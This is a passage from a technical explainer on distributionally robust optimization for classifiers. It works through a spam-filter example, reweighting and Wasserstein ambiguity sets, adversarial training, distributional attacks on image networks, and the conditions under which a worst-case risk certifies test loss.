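| Each bank alert | 0.8 | 10% | 10.6% | 10.4% | 25% |
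| Mislabelled message | 3.0 | 10% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 50% |
| Mean under these weights | | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

Chi-square and KL nearly agree because the radius is small. The appendix of *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expands the conjugate of a smooth $\phi$ as $\phi^*(s)\approx s+s^2/(2\phi''(1))$. Substituting this into the dual gives a worst-case mean of roughly $m+\sqrt{2\rho/\phi''(1)}\,s$, which depends on $\phi$ only through its curvature at 1. Kuhn and colleagues, among others, define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half, so their radius for the same set is 0.04.

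The standard-deviation formula is exact as long as it makes no weight negative, which in this example means up to a radius of about 2.04. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) states the general condition as a requirement that the losses vary enough. It also explains why the formula is useful to a developer who wants a filter with both a low mean loss and a low variance. The variance is generally not convex in the filter's parameters, even when the loss is, but the worst-case mean is convex whenever the loss is, so it is a tractable substitute.

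A radius of 0.02 protects against only slight shifts. For the worst-case mean to bound the mean loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample, the radius must allow all the weight to go to a group of exactly that size. This multiplies the group's weights by $1/\alpha$ and sets the others to zero, which gives a chi-square divergence of $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$. For $\alpha=20\%$ the radius must be 2. The worst-case mean of the ten losses is then 2.27, and the mislabelled message carries 67% of the weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the same protection with a larger radius, $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 8 in this case. In a sample of ten, a radius of 4.5 is already enough for the opponent to put all the weight on a single message, and he would choose the mislabelled one. CVaR at 20% also bounds the mean loss of every such group, but here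 it never gives one message more than half the weight. Leaving out the highest losses before computing the worst case can also limit the mislabelled message's influence.

### With the 0-1 loss, the ranking of filters does not change

The calculations so far used a surrogate loss, but users care about errors. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this kind of reweighting has surprisingly little effect when the loss counts errors.

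Their result for the 0-1 loss needs few premises. The ambiguity set is an f-divergence set with a fixed radius, the same for all filters, and the opponent may choose the weight of each example separately. Since all errors cost the same, the opponent gains nothing by weighting two of them differently, and because $\phi$ is convex, giving them equal weights never increases the divergence. He therefore needs only one weight for all the errors and another for all the correct verdicts. The worst-case error rate depends on the filter only through its ordinary error rate $p$. For the chi-square set it is

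$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

which rises with $p$ until it reaches 1, at $p=1/(1+2\rho)$. Of two filters, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, provided that its worst-case error is below 1. Once the opponent can move all the weight onto errors, every filter with at least that many errors scores 1 and the criterion can't separate them. The same theorem holds for any f-divergence set, on the training sample as well as on the underlying distribution.

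In the newsletter example, filter A has an ordinary error rate of 4.8% and filter B has one of 5.5%. With a chi-square radius of 0.02, their worst-case error rates are 9.1% and 10.1%, so DRO chooses A, as ERM does. DRO chose B when the opponent could change only the share of newsletters. An opponent who can reweight individual messages puts more weight on the ones the filter gets wrong, whether they are letters or newsletters.

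A developer might train several filters and keep the one with the lowest worst-case error on validation data. As long as that error is below 1, the same filter also has the lowest ordinary error, so computing the worst-case error is unnecessary.

### With a surrogate, the method amounts to a steeper loss

The surrogate loss used in training penalises some errors more than others, so the argument that assumes equal penalties no longer applies. Hu and colleagues give one result for an idealised case and another for finite samples.

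The idealised case assumes that the developer knows the distribution at the centre of the set and may choose any function as the filter. It also assumes that $\phi$ is differentiable, which excludes CVaR, and that the surrogate is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it over all functions also gives the lowest possible error rate. The surrogate must depend only on the margin or, with several classes, treat all classes alike. The logistic and hinge losses qualify. Under these assumptions, every filter that minimises the worst-case risk gives the most probable label under the central distribution for all inputs to which the opponent gives weight, except on a set of probability zero. At least one such filter does so for all other inputs too.

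The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the worst-case filter chose the less probable label for some kind of message. It would do so only if the opponent had raised that label's weight above the other's. But the filter has a lower loss on the label it chooses, so the opponent could increase the loss by moving a little weight back to the other label. That move also brings the weights closer together, so it does not increase the divergence. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

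With a finite sample, the premises are weaker and so is the conclusion. The loss must be differentiable, and the filter, which can be a linear rule or a deep neural network, must produce a single score. Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of the worst-case training problem, meaning a filter that no small change improves to first order, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. "Steeper" means that the slope of the new loss is the slope of the old one multiplied by a non-negative function that never decreases as the old loss grows. That multiplier is the opponent's weight, which is never smaller for a higher loss, and the gradient of the worst-case risk is the gradient of the losses under these weights. The steeper loss depends on the data, the model and the radius, so the developer can't write it down before training.

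With the KL set, if the losses are logistic and the opponent's $\lambda$ is 1, his weight on a message is proportional to $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. Multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by this weight gives the slope of the exponential loss, $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, up to a constant factor. At a margin of $-10$, the slope is nearly 1 in size for the logistic loss and about 22,000 for the exponential loss. A message that the filter confidently gets right can have such a margin if its label is false, so a single false label can dominate training.

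If the original surrogate is convex and depends on the margin, the steeper one is also convex. It is also classification-calibrated if the opponent gives positive weight to messages exactly on the boundary. Hu and colleagues consider this condition mild, and it always holds for KL, but it can fail for CVaR. In the ten-message example, the CVaR threshold is 0.8, and a message on the boundary would get no weight because its logistic loss is only $\log 2$, about 0.69.

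Hu and colleagues conclude that plain DRO targets the same classifier as ERM, the best one for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers. For finite samples, this conclusion goes somewhat beyond the theorem. A calibrated surrogate leads to the lowest ordinary error only if the class of filters is rich enough. With a restricted class, such as linear filters, a steeper loss can move the boundary and might help a hard group. Duchi and Namkoong report such gains on difficult subpopulations in several experiments, with moderately worse average performance. The ranking theorem doesn't rule out these gains, because it concerns the worst case over the entire set of reweightings, not the error on any particular group.

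### What happened on real data

Hu and colleagues compared ERM and plain DRO with a version of DRO in which the opponent must weight all examples in a group equally, and so can change the proportions of the groups but not the mix within each one. The ranking theorem no longer holds for this version, because two filters with the same overall error can have different error rates on individual groups.

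In the main experiment, the groups were the classes. The researchers trained linear models with cross-entropy, the several-class form of the logistic loss, and used cross-validation to choose the strength of an additional penalty on large coefficients. They used the KL divergence with a radius of 0.5. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test data. Each cell shows the ordinary error, then the error under the worst change in class proportions within the same radius.

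| Dataset | ERM | Plain DRO | DRO with weights tied within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Blood | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| Fourclass | 24.0 / 36.9 | 25.7 / 38.0 | 27.2 / 29.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 / 7.6 | 6.4 / 8.2 | 6.0 / 6.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 / 44.1 | 30.6 / 45.0 | 34.7 / 40.0 |
| Satimage | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
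| Letter | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |

On the Adult data, plain DRO performed almost exactly like ERM. Tying the weights raised the ordinary error by 3.4 percentage points and cut the error under class shift by 11.3 points. Plain DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets, and a lower error under class shift only on Blood and Letter. The tied version had a lower error than ERM under class shift on seven datasets and about the same error on Satimage.

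The researchers also formed groups from subcategories within the classes on four of the datasets. Plain DRO was worse than ERM on both measures for all four. The tied version lowered the error under shift on all four, but sometimes raised the ordinary error substantially. On Letter, the error under shift fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, while the ordinary error rose from 17.5% to 34.2%.

The comparison favours the tied version, since the test used the same groups, divergence and radius as its training. It shows that the method protects against a shift the developer has correctly anticipated. The failure of plain DRO is harder to dismiss, because it had the lowest worst-case risk of the three when measured by the surrogate loss, but this advantage did not carry over to errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers may be responsible, but they did not test this by removing or adding any.

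Free reweighting would also have produced a much higher worst-case error than the figures in the table. An opponent who can reweight individual examples within a KL radius of 0.5 can raise a classifier's error rate from 15.3% to about 59%. When the same opponent can change only the class proportions, ERM's error on Adult rises only to 30.4%.

In the ten-message example, suppose the developer ties the weights within two groups, one containing the two bank alerts and the other containing the remaining eight messages, including the mislabelled one. The groups' mean losses are 0.8 and 0.4625. With chi-square radius 0.02, the worst-case mean loss is 0.557, each bank alert gets a weight of 14%, and every other message gets 9%. The mislabelled message gets less weight than under ERM because its weight is tied to those of the other messages in its group, which has the lower mean loss. If the wrong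 label had placed it among the bank alerts, it would have raised their mean loss and gained weight along with them.

### When the model can fit every training example

The linear models in these experiments misclassified many training examples. Many neural networks are overparameterised, with far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions reweighting has almost no effect on the final model when the network can fit every label. Their results cover procedures that weight the examples at each step of training and then reduce the weighted loss. These include fixed weights, most forms of DRO, and Group DRO, which shifts weight toward whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss.

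The idea is easiest to see for a linear model with the squared loss. A gradient step changes the coefficients by

$$w\leftarrow w-a\sum_i q_i\,(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $a$ is the step size and $q_i$ is the current weight of example $i$. Whatever the weights, the change is a combination of the training inputs $x_i$. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits all the labels. Reweighting changes the route to that point, but any procedure that drives the training error to zero must end there. At zero loss, moreover, the opponent has nothing left to exploit, since all reweightings give the same average.

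Zhai and colleagues assume small steps and weights that converge to positive limits, to guarantee that the training error reaches zero. CVaR does not obviously meet the second condition, because at any step it gives most examples a weight of zero. The result still applies to CVaR if its training error reaches zero anyway. In a small demonstration, they trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, weighting by group size and Group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

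The same argument extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If the network is fully connected and has a smooth activation function and a particular initialization, the difference between the reweighted model's predictions and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width grows.

For classification with the logistic loss, no finite set of coefficients brings the loss to zero, so the coefficients grow without limit. For linear models with linearly independent inputs, the direction of the coefficients converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin on the training examples, again provided that the example weights converge to positive values. This maximum-margin classifier does not depend on the weights. Zhai and colleagues could not extend the unregularised result to neural networks with the logistic loss, because the linear approximation breaks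 down as the coefficients grow.

Regularisation, a penalty on moving the coefficients away from their starting values, can make the example weights matter again. The model then has to trade off fitting the data against staying near its starting point, and the weights influence which examples it fits less well. A weak penalty is not enough. For wide networks with the squared loss, if the average training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. With the logistic loss, the regularised network agrees with a maximum-margin classifier on every input that the maximum-margin classifier separates by a wide enough margin, and the required margin shrinks with $\epsilon$. In the demonstration with six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of strength 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different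 solutions and kept the training loss from reaching zero.

These theorems assume sufficiently long training, so they do not cover early stopping, where the developer ends training before the model has fitted all the training examples. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting with early stopping has beaten ERM on some easy tasks, but add that it brought no significant improvement in two large comparisons on more realistic data. Very wide networks may also be a poor guide to the networks people use in practice. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), still concludes that reweighting usually doesn't work as expected.

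Changing the loss can restore the weights' influence without a strong penalty. Zhai and colleagues point to a loss whose tail falls off as a power of the margin, more slowly than the exponential tail of the logistic loss. With this loss, the final direction of a linear classifier depends on the weights. Requiring wider margins on smaller groups also changes the solution when the model fits every example. Both methods let a developer favour rare groups in an overparameterised model, but neither distinguishes a rare example from a mislabelled one.

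## Worst cases made by moving the training examples

Reweighting the training messages cannot produce one that spells "free" as "fr33" if none of them already does. An opponent who moves examples can create such a message, but each change uses up part of a budget.

To set the budget, the developer first chooses a distance between messages, such as the Euclidean distance $\|x'-x\|$ between their feature lists. A transport plan for turning the sample into another distribution $Q$ lists how much of the probability $1/n$ on each training message goes to each destination. Each plan moves the probability some average distance, and the Wasserstein distance from the sample to $Q$ is the smallest such average. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ within the radius $\rho$. Labels stay fixed here because changing one counts as an infinite distance (a finite distance would let the opponent relabel messages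 too).

### From a budget to a price

The opponent has to divide one budget among $n$ messages, each of which can go anywhere. A duality argument separates the messages by replacing the budget with a price. Suppose each unit of distance costs the opponent $\lambda$. The most he can get from message $i$ is then

$$\psi_i(\lambda)=\sup_{x'}\ \big[\ell(f;x',y_i)-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|\big].$$

By this definition, the loss at any destination $x'$ is at most $\psi_i(\lambda)+\lambda\|x'-x_i\|$. Now average both sides over a transport plan that stays within the budget. The left side becomes the expected loss under $Q$, and the average distance on the right is at most $\rho$, so

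$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \leq\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i(\lambda).$$

This holds for every $\lambda\geq0$ and every $Q$ in the set, so the lowest value of the right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Under suitable conditions on the loss and the distance, it equals the worst-case risk. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) credit this result to Blanchet and Murthy, Gao and Kleywegt, and Zhang and colleagues.

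The search over all distributions has become a search for one penalty rate and $n$ separate searches for the messages' new positions. Each message moves to the position that maximizes its loss minus the penalty for moving there. If the rate is too low, the messages move too far and exceed the budget, and if it is too high, they leave some of the budget unused. The remaining step, finding the best position for each message, is easy for linear filters and hard for neural networks.

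### For linear filters, the worst case is a norm penalty

The dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, is the largest change in the score $w\cdot x$ that a move of length 1 can cause. The hinge loss rises by at most one when the margin falls by one, so a move of length $t$ adds at most $t\|w\|_*$ to the loss. If the penalty per unit of distance is $\lambda=\|w\|_*$, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, and $\psi_i$ is the loss on the original message. The worst-case risk is therefore at most the average loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$.

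If the features are unbounded, the opponent can get as close to this limit as he likes. He takes a small share $m$ of the probability from one message and moves it a distance $\rho/m$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. This uses exactly the budget. The loss on the moved share rises by at least $\rho\|w\|_*/m-c$, where $c$ depends only on the message's original margin, so the average loss rises by at least $\rho\|w\|_*-mc$. As $m$ shrinks, this approaches $\rho\|w\|_*$. The argument works for the logistic loss as well, whose slope never exceeds 1 and approaches 1 for large errors. For both losses,

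$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f;x_i,y_i)+\rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

If a filter has weights $(3,4)$ and distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is also Euclidean and equals $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ for these weights, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the average hinge loss. A spam message with a score of 0.8 has a hinge loss of 0.2. Lowering its two features by 0.06 and 0.08 moves it a distance of 0.1, lowers its score by $3\times0.06+4\times0.08=0.5$ and raises its loss to 0.7. If no message has a margin above 1, the opponent can raise the average loss by the full 0.5 by moving every message 0.1 in the direction that lowers its margin fastest.

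If every margin is 3, short moves leave the hinge loss at zero, so the opponent raises the average loss more by using the budget to move a few messages far. Moving 1% of the probability a distance of 10 gives those messages a loss of 48 and raises the average by 0.48. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100 raises it by 0.498. Real emails may be unable to reach these points, since word counts cannot be negative. With bounded features, the formula is still an upper bound, but it may exceed the true worst case.

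The choice of distance determines the penalty. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the same filter has a penalty of $0.1\times7=0.7$. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the penalty is 0.4.

Developers used norm penalties to prevent overfitting long before anyone derived them this way. Kuhn and colleagues think the robustness interpretation helps explain in theory why regularisation works so well in practice. Under this result, every message keeps its weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so this kind of DRO treats wrong labels quite differently from reweighting. In the earlier sample of ten, the mislabelled message would count for 10%, as it does under ERM, compared with 50% under CVaR. The penalty reduces the message's influence only indirectly,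 by keeping the classifier's weights small.

The worst-case risk can be infinite if the loss grows too fast. Moving a share $m$ of the data a distance $\rho/m$ keeps the average distance moved at $\rho$. Under the exponential loss, as $m$ shrinks, the loss on the moved share can grow faster than $1/m$, so the worst-case risk is infinite at any positive radius unless all the weights are zero.

### A separate limit for every example

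Developers can also limit how far each example may move. The worst-case risk is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\leq\rho}\ \ell(f;x',y_i).$$

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the training examples when each input is moved by up to $\rho$ to make its loss as large as possible. It is a common defence against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs designed to make a model err. Each step alters the current training examples within this limit to raise their losses, then updates the classifier on the altered versions. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat. If someone has already moved each training input by at most $\rho$ without changing its label, the worst-case average loss is also an upper bound on the average loss on the original sample.

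For a linear filter with the hinge loss, the inner maximum is $\max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\rho\|w\|_*)$, because the opponent can lower each margin by at most $\rho\|w\|_*$. With weights $(3,4)$ and a limit of 0.1, a margin of 3 falls to 2.5 and the hinge loss stays at zero. If all the margins are 3, the worst-case risk is zero under the individual limit and 0.5 under the average limit.

Both limits belong to a family indexed by an exponent $p$. In the set of order $p$, the average of the $p$-th powers of the distances is at most $\rho^p$. The average limit is the case $p=1$, and the individual limit is the case $p=\infty$. As $p$ grows, long moves count more relative to short ones, and the set for a given radius $\rho$ gets smaller.

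For a neural network, the inner maximum generally has no formula. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves the input back whenever it goes beyond the limit. The loss surface can have many peaks, so the attack may miss the worst input and make the classifier look safer than it is.

### Fixing the price for neural networks

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) penalizes movement of the training examples at a fixed rate instead of capping the total movement. For each example, the method searches for the altered input that maximizes the loss minus this penalty, then updates the network on the altered inputs. For smooth losses, the paper proves that this method achieves moderate robustness with little more computation or data than ERM.

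A smooth loss makes the worst case easier to find when the penalty for moving an example is large enough. Let the penalty for moving $x_i$ to $x'$ be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x_i\|^2$, and suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\lambda>L$, the penalty curves upward more than the loss can, so the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave and gradient ascent quickly reaches its single peak. With a smaller $\lambda$, there may be several peaks, and a search that stops at a lower one underestimates the worst case.

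A large penalty also keeps the training examples from moving far, so the guarantee covers only moderate robustness. ReLU networks generally have no finite $L$, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero.

For a linear filter with weights $(3,4)$ and the logistic loss, $L$ is $25/4=6.25$, so a penalty coefficient of 10 is high enough. A correctly classified message with a margin of 5 moves about 0.003, while a message on the boundary moves 0.45. A message with a margin of $-5$, perhaps a mislabelled one, moves 0.50. The slope of the logistic loss is already nearly at its maximum there, so moving this message hardly changes its influence on the filter.

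The developer learns the radius afterwards. Let $\hat\rho^2$ be the average squared distance that the examples moved. The duality argument shows that no distribution whose average squared distance from the sample is at most $\hat\rho^2$ has an expected loss above

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\hat\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{x'}\Big[\ell(f;x',y_i)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x_i\|^2\Big].$$

The altered examples have exactly this average loss, so they are a worst case for the radius $\hat\rho$ if the search found the true maxima. For any other radius $\rho$, the same expression with $\rho$ in place of $\hat\rho$ is still an upper bound on the worst-case average loss.

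### Counting errors under average and individual limits

With the 0-1 loss, an opponent gains nothing by moving an example only part of the way to the decision boundary, and nothing extra by moving it farther than the boundary. Suppose a filter correctly classifies ten examples at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 from the boundary, and that an example on the boundary counts as an error, as it does for Le and colleagues.

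An average budget of 0.06 lets the opponent move the ten examples a total distance of 0.6. He causes the most errors by moving the examples nearest the boundary first. The distances of the nearest three add up to $0.1+0.2+0.3=0.6$, so the worst-case error is 30%. If each example can move at most 0.06, even the nearest can't reach the boundary, and the worst-case error is zero. With $p=2$, the squared distances can total at most 0.036. Moving the nearest example uses 0.01 of this, and moving all of the next would use 0.04. The opponent can move part of an example's probability, so he uses the remaining 0.026 to move 65% of the second example, and the worst-case error is 16.5%.

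Unlike an opponent who freely reweights the training examples, one who moves them can change which filter has the lowest worst-case error. Suppose filter A classifies all ten examples correctly, each 0.05 from the boundary, while filter B gets one wrong and the other nine are at a distance of 1. ERM would choose A. But with an average budget of 0.06, the opponent can make A wrong on all ten examples, while raising B's error only from 10% to 16%.

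For linear filters, the price argument gives a training objective. A correctly classified example at distance $d$ is worth $\max(0,\,1-\lambda d)$ to the opponent, since he pays $\lambda d$ for an error worth 1. An example that is already wrong is worth 1. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any verdict, so one can scale them until $\|w\|_*=\lambda$, which makes $\lambda d$ equal to the margin. Minimising the worst-case error then means minimising

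$$\rho\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)\big).$$

Each term in the sum is a ramp loss, which is a hinge loss capped at 1. Le and colleagues attribute a reformulation of this kind to Ho-Nguyen and Wright. Because of the cap, one mislabeled example can add at most $1/n$ to the average, however large its hinge loss is. But the ramp loss isn't convex. The hinge loss is convex and never smaller than the ramp loss, so using it instead gives an upper bound on the worst-case error, but it doesn't limit the effect of a wrong label.

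### How a surrogate can prefer the worse classifier

Le and colleagues asked which losses rank classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error for every sample and radius. The only such losses are positive multiples of the 0-1 loss plus an offset that may depend on the label. This rules out the hinge, logistic and cross-entropy losses, because they can fall when a classifier becomes more confident about inputs it already gets right. The same condition is necessary when the radius is zero and the examples can't move, so the problem comes from surrogate losses in general.

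Their second theorem shows how large the mismatch can be. For each of these losses and any positive radius, one can choose a sample and two classifiers so that the classifier with the lower worst-case surrogate risk has a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100%, while the other makes no errors even in the worst case.

A simplified version with the logistic loss shows how this happens. One classifier gets every input right with a margin of only 0.01, so its loss is 0.688 everywhere. Another is wrong on 90% of the examples, with a margin of $-0.01$ and a loss of 0.698, and is right on the remaining 10% with so much confidence that the loss there is nearly zero. Its average loss is about 0.63. If the scores are constant over wide regions around the examples, moving the examples barely changes the losses, and the second classifier still has the lower average loss.

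The theorem allows any scoring function, including ones that jump between neighbouring inputs, so it doesn't show that training will produce such a classifier. The evidence from trained networks is milder. Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, with eight other networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They point to one network that had higher accuracy than the ResNet-18 under attack but also higher cross-entropy loss, for $p=1$, $2$ and $\infty$. They also found complete reversals, in which the classifier with the lower loss was wrong and the other right, but each of these comparisons used a single image chosen to produce the effect.

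### What distributional attacks measured

Computing a network's worst-case error requires the exact distance from every image to the decision boundary, which usually can't be computed. Le and colleagues estimate the error from below with a two-stage attack. For each correctly classified image, the first stage moves step by step toward several of the most plausible wrong labels. When the prediction changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to find a point close to the boundary. The second stage solves a linear programme that divides the budget among these points to cause as many errors as possible. Earlier attacks moved each image's whole probability to one altered version, without dividing the budget in this way.

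The experiments covered 18 networks. The distance was the largest change in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the radius was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one ResNet-18 per dataset under the attack that lowered it most, of those tried.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | Individual limit | $p=2$ | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
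| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.2 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5 | 27.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | 52.9 | 25.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Good accuracy under an individual limit is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy under an average limit of the same size. An attack under the average limit needn't make enormous changes to a few images, as it did with the unbounded linear filter. On CIFAR-10, the attack caused errors on a further 71.7% of the images, so it moved those images by no more than about 11/255 on average.

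Optimising the allocation made the attack much stronger. For $p=2$ on CIFAR-10, an earlier Wasserstein attack reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.7%. Adding points found by repeated halving and dividing the budget optimally lowered this to 31.4%, and the new search for nearby errors lowered it to 25.2%. The new search gave the lowest accuracy for $p=2$ on all 18 networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network by this measure had an accuracy of 93.7% on unaltered images, 58.7% under the earlier attack and 42.6% under the new search.

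When each example has its own limit and there is no budget to share, the new method helped little, and other attacks usually found more errors. These figures are all upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search could find closer boundary points.

### Upper bounds that follow the growth of the loss

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The usual bound relies on a Lipschitz constant $K$, the most the loss can rise per unit of distance. The worst-case risk is then at most the average loss plus $K\rho$. For the linear filters above, $K=\|w\|_*$ and the bound is exact. For a deep network, developers often estimate $K$ layer by layer, and the estimate can be far too high.

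*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the linear term $K\rho$ with a concave function of $\rho$. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss from moving any training example by at most $t$, and let $C(t)$ be the lowest concave function that never falls below $\Delta(t)$. If a piece of probability moves a distance $t$, its loss rises by at most $C(t)$. Because $C$ is concave, the average of $C$ over all the distances moved is at most $C$ of the average distance, which is at most $C(\rho)$. The worst-case risk when the average distance is limited to $\rho$ is therefore at most the average loss on the training examples plus $C(\rho)$. When the loss has a Lipschitz constant $K$, the line $Kt$ is concave and never falls below $\Delta(t)$, so $C(\rho)$ is at most $K\rho$ and the new bound is never worse than the linear one.

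It can also cover losses that have no Lipschitz constant, such as the 0-1 loss. In the example with ten distances, $\Delta(t)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $t=0.1$. The lowest concave function above it rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=0.1$, so at a budget of 0.06 the bound is 60%. The true worst-case error is 30%. The bound is loose because $\Delta$ is computed as if all ten examples were as close to the boundary as the nearest one. Chu also gives a lower bound, about 17.6% here, which corresponds to giving each example an equal share of the budget.

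Computing $\Delta$ for a whole network is often intractable, so Chu combines concave bounds for the individual layers. This helps with layers whose output levels off. A sigmoid unit, for example, has outputs between 0 and 1 and a maximum slope of 1/4. If its input changes by 10, the Lipschitz bound on the change in output is 2.5, which is larger than the unit's whole output range, while the concave bound is 0.987. Tanh units, softmax and normalisation layers benefit similarly.

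For a network made only of linear layers, ReLU units and the cross-entropy loss, however, the layer-wise concave bound is the same as the Lipschitz bound. Chu compared the bounds numerically only on a regression task, in which a small tanh network predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from 1,000 locations. The layer-wise bound was clearly tighter there. The classification experiment, on handwritten digits, measured the gap between training and test accuracy, so it doesn't show how tight the bound is for a classifier.

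## How large the ambiguity set must be, and what is then guaranteed

A developer can compute a worst-case risk for any radius, but the result bounds the loss on future mail only if the ambiguity set is large enough. The basic argument takes one line. If the test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, then for every filter $f$

$$R_{P_{\text{test}}}(f)\ \leq\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(f),$$

because the maximum runs over the test distribution too. The inequality holds for all filters at once, including the one that training picked after looking at the data. Unlike a guarantee for ERM, it needs no limit on the number or complexity of the candidate filters. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call such a bound a certificate. Its reliability is the probability that it holds, over the random draw of the training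 sample.

### What the argument takes for granted

The bound applies to the loss used in training, which is rarely the error rate. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, so a worst-case hinge loss of 0.3 guarantees an error rate of at most 30%. The logistic loss is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every error, so a worst-case logistic loss of 0.3 guarantees an error rate of at most about 43%. If the worst-case hinge loss is 1 or more, it gives no useful bound on the error rate.

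The argument also needs the right distribution in the set. Results about sampling error concern the training distribution, and the developer cares about the test distribution. Since the Wasserstein distance $W$ obeys the triangle inequality,

$$W(\hat P_n,P_{\text{test}})\leq W(\hat P_n,P_{\text{train}})+W(P_{\text{train}},P_0)+W(P_0,P_{\text{test}}).$$

To cover the test distribution, the radius must allow for sampling error, contamination and shift together. The sample size helps bound the sampling error, but limits on contamination and shift have to come from outside the training data.

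A confidence of 95% means that the method's set misses its target for at most one sample in twenty. That confidence no longer holds if a developer tries several radii and reports the most favorable bound.

Finally, the guarantee depends on computing the worst-case risk. The inequality holds for any filter with its own worst-case risk, so the filter doesn't have to be the best one. But the searches used for neural networks can miss the worst distribution, in which case they underestimate the worst-case risk and the number they return is not a certificate.

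### The radius that coverage needs

For data in $d>2$ dimensions from a distribution without heavy tails, a Wasserstein radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ is enough to cover the training distribution with high confidence. Halving the radius then takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The table shows the rates without their constants.

| Examples | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/d}$, $d=3$ | $d=10$ | $d=3{,}000$ |
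|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.995 |

With a feature for each of 3,000 words, a thousandfold increase in the data barely changes the radius.

Even with a better proof, a Wasserstein ball that is guaranteed to contain the true distribution must be large when there are many features. Suppose that ten features are spread uniformly over a unit cube, and there are 10,000 training messages. Balls of radius 0.338 around the messages cover at most half the cube, so at least half of new mail lies farther than that from every training message. Turning the sample into the true distribution therefore requires moving at least half the probability at least that far, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.169 for any sample. For a linear filter whose weights have norm 5, a radius of 0.169 adds 0.85 to the hinge loss, which leaves almost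 no room for a useful bound on errors.

If changing an example's label moves it an infinite distance, the ambiguity set contains the training distribution only when the share of spam in the sample exactly equals the true share, which almost never happens. The distance must therefore be finite for the set to contain that distribution.

The moment sets described earlier reach coverage much faster, because only a finite number of averages have to fall within their intervals. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that different distributions can share the same moments, so the worst-case risk need not approach the true risk as data accumulate.

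### Radii of order one over the square root of n

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) stresses that coverage is sufficient but not necessary for a bound on the test loss. By a classical duality result, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Covering the training distribution therefore means protecting the developer against every such function, even the distance to the nearest training message. In the example above, that distance averages zero on the sample and at least 0.169 on new mail, but no linear filter has a loss of that shape.

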